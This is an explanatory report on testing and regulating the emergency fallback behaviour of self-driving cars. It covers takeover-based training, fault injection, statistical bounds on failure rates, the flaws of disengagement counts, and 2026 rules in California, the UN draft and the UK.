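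$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\gamma\right)+\log\sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here π is the probability that the planner gives to an action, y_w is the expert's action, y_l is the action the planner rates most probable, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants β and γ were both 0.1. If the planner gives 10% to the expert's action and 60% to y_l, the penalty is 0.098. If it gives them 30% and 40%, the penalty falls to 0.015. The penalty is zero once the expert's action is the most probable.

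| Training on takeovers | Driving score (out of 100) | Successful routes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4 |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| Preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Both, one round | 65.9 | 34.9 |
| Both, four rounds | 71.4 | 40.8 |
| The expert, with exact data | 96.3 | 83.5 |

Each new round used takeovers from the latest version of the planner. Performance stopped improving after the fourth round, well short of the expert's results. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying planner, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise whether they are red or green. More takeovers can't supply that missing information. Human takeovers would also be less consistent than those of a simulated expert that always has the exact position of every object.

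### Failures that never reach the log

Takeover data contains only the failures that triggered a takeover. In TakeAD, a planner that stayed still at a green light with its wheels straight would meet neither of the expert's two conditions for taking over, so the data would include few corrections for this failure. After training, the planner still needed the rule that made it creep forward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the missing traffic-light information, but their choice of triggers may also have contributed.

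Fleets that rely on human takeovers have the same problem. Suppose a planner brakes too late 100 times and passes cyclists too closely 100 times, and drivers intervene in 90 of the late-braking cases but only 20 of the close passes. Late braking then appears in the log four and a half times as often, so a planner trained on the log gets far more examples of correcting late braking than of giving cyclists room. Engineers could correct for this by giving more weight to the cyclist cases, though weighting can't help with a type of error that never appears in the log. To choose the weight, they need to estimate how often drivers miss close passes, which requires reviewing a random sample of drives in which nobody intervened.

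The log also includes events that were not failures. A driver may take over from a planner that was about to brake anyway. Waymo notes in its blackout filing that nobody can be certain a car needed the remote help it received without an expert review of each stop. The human's action may also be wrong. If engineers had trained the planner on the remote agent's answer in Austin, it would have learned to drive past a school bus that was loading children.

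When a tow truck removes a car, the company gets a recording of the failure but no demonstration of how to drive out of it. Such demonstrations are some of the most useful training examples, and engineers then have to create them in a simulator or on a test track.

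## Testing the fallback and judging the evidence for it

A good planner rarely fails, so its fallback hardly ever runs on the road. To test the fallback, engineers have to make the system fail on purpose, then track what happens until the car is driving again or someone has taken it away.

### Causing the failure

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something and record how the system responds. They might unplug a camera, delay the messages between two computers or switch off the main computer while the car is moving.

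A learned planner can go wrong even when every part is working, so engineers need to inject bad plans too, such as a path that leads between the cones into a closed lane. Pek and Althoff did something similar by writing a planner that drove a BMW at a foam car. But an injected mistake may be easier to catch than a real one. The BMW's software had an accurate description of the scene, while a real planner may go wrong because of a perception error that also makes the checker miss the bad plan. Engineers therefore need to include unfamiliar scenes in which the planner fails without an injected mistake, such as a flooded lane or an officer waving cars through a red light.

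Engineers can also trigger the fallback when nothing is wrong, which tests it separately from the alarm. They can estimate how often an alarm comes in time (d in the earlier formula) from scenes in which the planner fails by itself, and how often the fallback then prevents the harm (f) from forced triggers. If all the forced triggers happen on quiet roads, the measured f will be too high, because real alarms tend to come in scenes that are hard to drive through.

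### Choosing the moment and the end of the test

A fallback that works on an empty, straight road may fail halfway through a lane change, on a level crossing or just after the road's shoulder ends. Engineers can look for the worst moment by triggering the fallback at every second of a simulated 20-minute drive, which takes 1,200 runs. Repeating these at four traffic densities, each with the remote link working, slow or cut, brings the total to 14,400. At one minute per run, that takes ten days on one computer or about two and a half hours on 100.

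Engineers should also vary when they cut the link, because a car that loses it before asking for help faces a different situation from one halfway along a path an agent has suggested. If the company allows remote driving, they should also test cutting the link while a person is driving remotely.

In the San Francisco blackout, the main trouble was a queue of requests from many cars. A test with one car and one idle agent would have missed it. A company could reproduce the problem by making hundreds of simulated cars send requests to its real agents at the same time.

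A test that ends too early can miss the worst part of a failure. If engineers had recreated the Cruise crash and ended the test when the car first stopped, they would have missed the car dragging the pedestrian, which began a twentieth of a second later. Continuing the test for half an hour would also test the hazard lights, the emergency hotline, the roadside crew and the battery.

### Simulation, test track and public road

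Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of dangerous cases, and engineers can rerun each one with only one thing changed. The results are only as good as the models of the sensors, the tyres and the other drivers. If the simulator pauses while a slow model runs, as in the *AutoAgent0* tests, the results can also leave out the delay.

A track test uses the car's real brakes and computers, with their real delays, so it can show whether the car stops where the simulator predicted. Engineers can also disconnect parts without endangering the public. But each run takes time to set up, and a foam car doesn't behave like an impatient driver. Tracks are therefore best for checking the simulator on a sample of cases, including some that engineers didn't use when building it.

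Only driving on public roads can show how often the fallback activates in real traffic and how people outside the test react to it. Engineers can measure false alarms there at little risk by running a new monitor in the background, with no control over the car. Missed failures are harder to count, because someone has to find them in the recordings. Engineers can't responsibly disable a car's sensors in rush-hour traffic, so public roads provide little evidence on the worst cases.

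GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed UN technical regulation that requires manufacturers to use all three settings. This is sensible if they also compare the results. If a fallback stops within its lane in 99% of simulated runs but 80% of track runs, the simulator is unreliable, and combining the two sets of runs would hide that.

### Measures that belong together

A company can improve almost any single measure of a fallback by making another worse. Anyone judging the system therefore needs all of the following measures, taken on the same software with the same alarm threshold.

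| Measure | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|
| Missed failures | A monitor that always raises the alarm misses none |
| False alarms per 1,000 km | A monitor that is switched off raises none |
| Lead time | A good average can hide alarms that came too late |
| Share of manoeuvres completed | Braking in a fast lane may count as a success |
| Where the cars stopped | A shoulder may be safe by day and dangerous in fog |
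| Time until the road is clear | A short average can hide a few cars that blocked it for hours |
| Harm during the fallback | Crashes are rare, so a small test may contain none |

For the last measure, testers can also count near misses, such as the driver behind having to brake hard. Near misses are more common than crashes, but someone has to define them before the test begins. Where possible, testers should also estimate what would have happened without the fallback. A minor collision during an emergency stop may be a good result if the car would otherwise have hit a pedestrian.

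### The rule of three

A long run of successes doesn't prove that a fallback never fails, but it does limit how often it is likely to fail. Suppose the fallback fails with probability p each time. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a statistical approximation, 3,000 independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but confirming that would take more trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630, and engineers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

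Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the fleet needs its fallback. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week, roughly as far as Waymo's, and needed its fallback once every 10,000 km, it would use the fallback about 640 times a week. At that failure rate, the fallback would fail about once every 11 days.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent. If engineers create 3,000 runs by making 100 small variations of each of 30 scenes, the variations of one scene may all succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is almost 10%. The 14,400 runs from a single simulated drive have the same weakness, which makes them a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, though they are useful for finding bad moments.

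The bound also applies only to the conditions that the engineers sampled, in the same proportions. Three thousand stops on dry roads don't bound the failure rate in snow. A new version of the planner may change which scenes trigger the fallback, so the old trials count towards the new version only if engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the results.

### Why disengagements per mile mislead

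For years, people compared self-driving companies by how rarely their test cars disengaged. A low count can come from a good planner or from an alarm that misses the planner's errors. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 km, and each company's planner makes 20 dangerous errors. Their test drivers take over only when the car raises an alarm.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors with an alarm | 18 | 4 |
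| Dangerous errors without an alarm | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | 12 | 1 |
| Disengagements | 30 | 5 |

Company B disengages a sixth as often but has eight times as many silent failures.

Routes can distort the comparison just as much. If a system disengages once every 1,000 km in a city and once every 20,000 km on a motorway, a company that drives it 100,000 km will report about 15 disengagements with 90% of the distance on motorways, but about 91 with 90% in the city.

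Companies can also differ in which takeovers they count. One may include every time a cautious driver touches the brake, while another leaves out takeovers it considers unnecessary. If the public ranks companies by the count, the companies have a reason to tell their test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure doesn't work for a car without a driver, which may block a junction without anyone taking the wheel.

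### What California collects instead

California's new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, no longer require disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and other commenters had asked for a narrower measure.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces the old reports with several monthly ones. The reporting duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, which will be late August 2026 at the earliest.

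- **System failures.** A company testing with drivers must report each time a driver took over because of a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. It can't leave a case out because a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.
- **Immobilisations.** A company testing without drivers must report each time a car stopped in an active lane, couldn't continue, and needed someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
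- **Hard braking.** Both kinds of company must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it cut the speed by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h).
- **Distance.** Both must report how far each car drove in autonomous mode, separately for testing with and without drivers.

The immobilisation reports clearly improve the evidence for judging fallbacks. They include the location, the speed limit, how long the car stood before someone drove it, and how it was finally moved. They also record whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stuck cars within 50 metres. The hard-braking reports give some evidence on false alarms, because the company must name the type of object that triggered the braking, and the options include "no recognized object".

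However, the definition of an immobilisation would exclude most of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout, no matter how long the cars had blocked a junction, because they later drove on by themselves. It also excludes a car that stops on a dangerous shoulder. The form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to move a car, but this doesn't fit the definition, so companies may differ in whether they report such cases.

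The system-failure reports have a different weakness, which is that the company has to decide whether a malfunction occurred. That is easy for a dead camera but not for a learned planner that misread a row of cones. The definition covers degraded driving, so one company could reasonably report the misreading, but another might treat it as an ordinary driver intervention. The required details also don't include whether the car raised an alarm before the driver took over, so an outsider still can't tell Company A from Company B.

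California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to complete a minimum test distance before it can offer a commercial service. The minimum is 50,000 miles for most cars. For heavy trucks, it is 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. If a car needed its fallback once every 10,000 km, 50,000 miles would include about eight uses. Even if all eight succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The test distance therefore provides very little evidence about the fallback, though it may be a reasonable check on ordinary driving.

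### Who asks for evidence and who prescribes behaviour

UN Regulation 157 prescribes what the car must do, including the ten-second wait, and ISO 23793-1 sets requirements for simple stops. Other rules and standards mostly let the company choose the manoeuvre but require evidence that it is safe.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. Koopman, who has criticised both Waymo and Cruise, led the drafting. ISO 21448, published in 2022, is also voluntary and covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that can occur when nothing has broken. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles.

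| | Evidence it requires | Behaviour it prescribes for the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case that an independent assessor reviews | No particular manoeuvre |
| ISO 21448 | A search for conditions that lead to hazardous behaviour, and tests of the remaining risk | No particular manoeuvre |
| Draft UN regulation | A safety management system, a safety case and reports from cars in service | Reaching a "mitigated risk condition" when necessary |
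| UK Act | Enough to satisfy the government that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Enough time for a person to take over, and a safe response if they don't |
| California's rules | A description of the safety case, with test data | A minimal risk condition, by a method the company describes |

California also requires a company applying to test driverless cars to explain how its car would still come to a controlled stop if the fallback itself failed.

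The UN regulation on automated driving systems is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries party to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. It would enter into force the day it is adopted, in late January 2027 at the earliest. Its provisional number is 185.

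The draft's reporting rules had a gap for unsafe fallbacks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that companies would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop would not trigger that report either. A car could therefore force another driver to swerve and then stop just beyond a blind bend, and its fallback would still count as a success. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes to the fallback requirements in June, but its summary doesn't show whether they closed the gap.

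The UK Act does not specify how many seconds a takeover may take. The car must keep driving safely and legally while the person gets ready, which is as difficult for a learned planner as the ten-second wait in Regulation 157. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a similar benchmark in the UN draft. Such a benchmark is easier to apply to ordinary driving than to fallbacks, since competent humans rarely have to stop because they can no longer interpret the road.

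### Judging a planner that nobody can read

None of these rules and standards bans a planner for making decisions people can't interpret, but they differ in what the company must provide instead of a readable explanation.

ISO 21448 fits the problem best because it covers failures that happen while every part is working, such as a planner misreading cones. Its method is to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and reduce the risk from each. Engineers can work out some of these conditions, such as glare that exceeds a camera's limits, from the specification of a modular stack, but with an end-to-end network they have to discover most of them by testing. The hazards they haven't found are the hardest to address, since they can only sample more driving and calculate a bound on the risk those hazards pose.

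Under UL 4600, a company has to justify its use of machine learning, including the training data, but it can choose how. It might argue that the planner is reliable enough, or that a separate checker and a verified stop limit the harm when the planner fails. The second argument makes it easier to accept a planner whose decisions people can't interpret, but only if the company can show that the planner and the checker don't fail in the same situations.

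California requires the safety case to cover "artificial intelligence safety", which the DMV describes as risks unique to machine learning. The company has to explain how its evidence supports the argument, but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. The company can also redact confidential business information from the public version. A reader outside the company may therefore be able to follow the argument for a fallback but not check the trials behind it.

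Under the UK Act, a self-driving car is judged by how it drives, so the company doesn't have to explain each of the car's decisions. Regulators therefore depend heavily on the company's own records, and the Act makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information from them.
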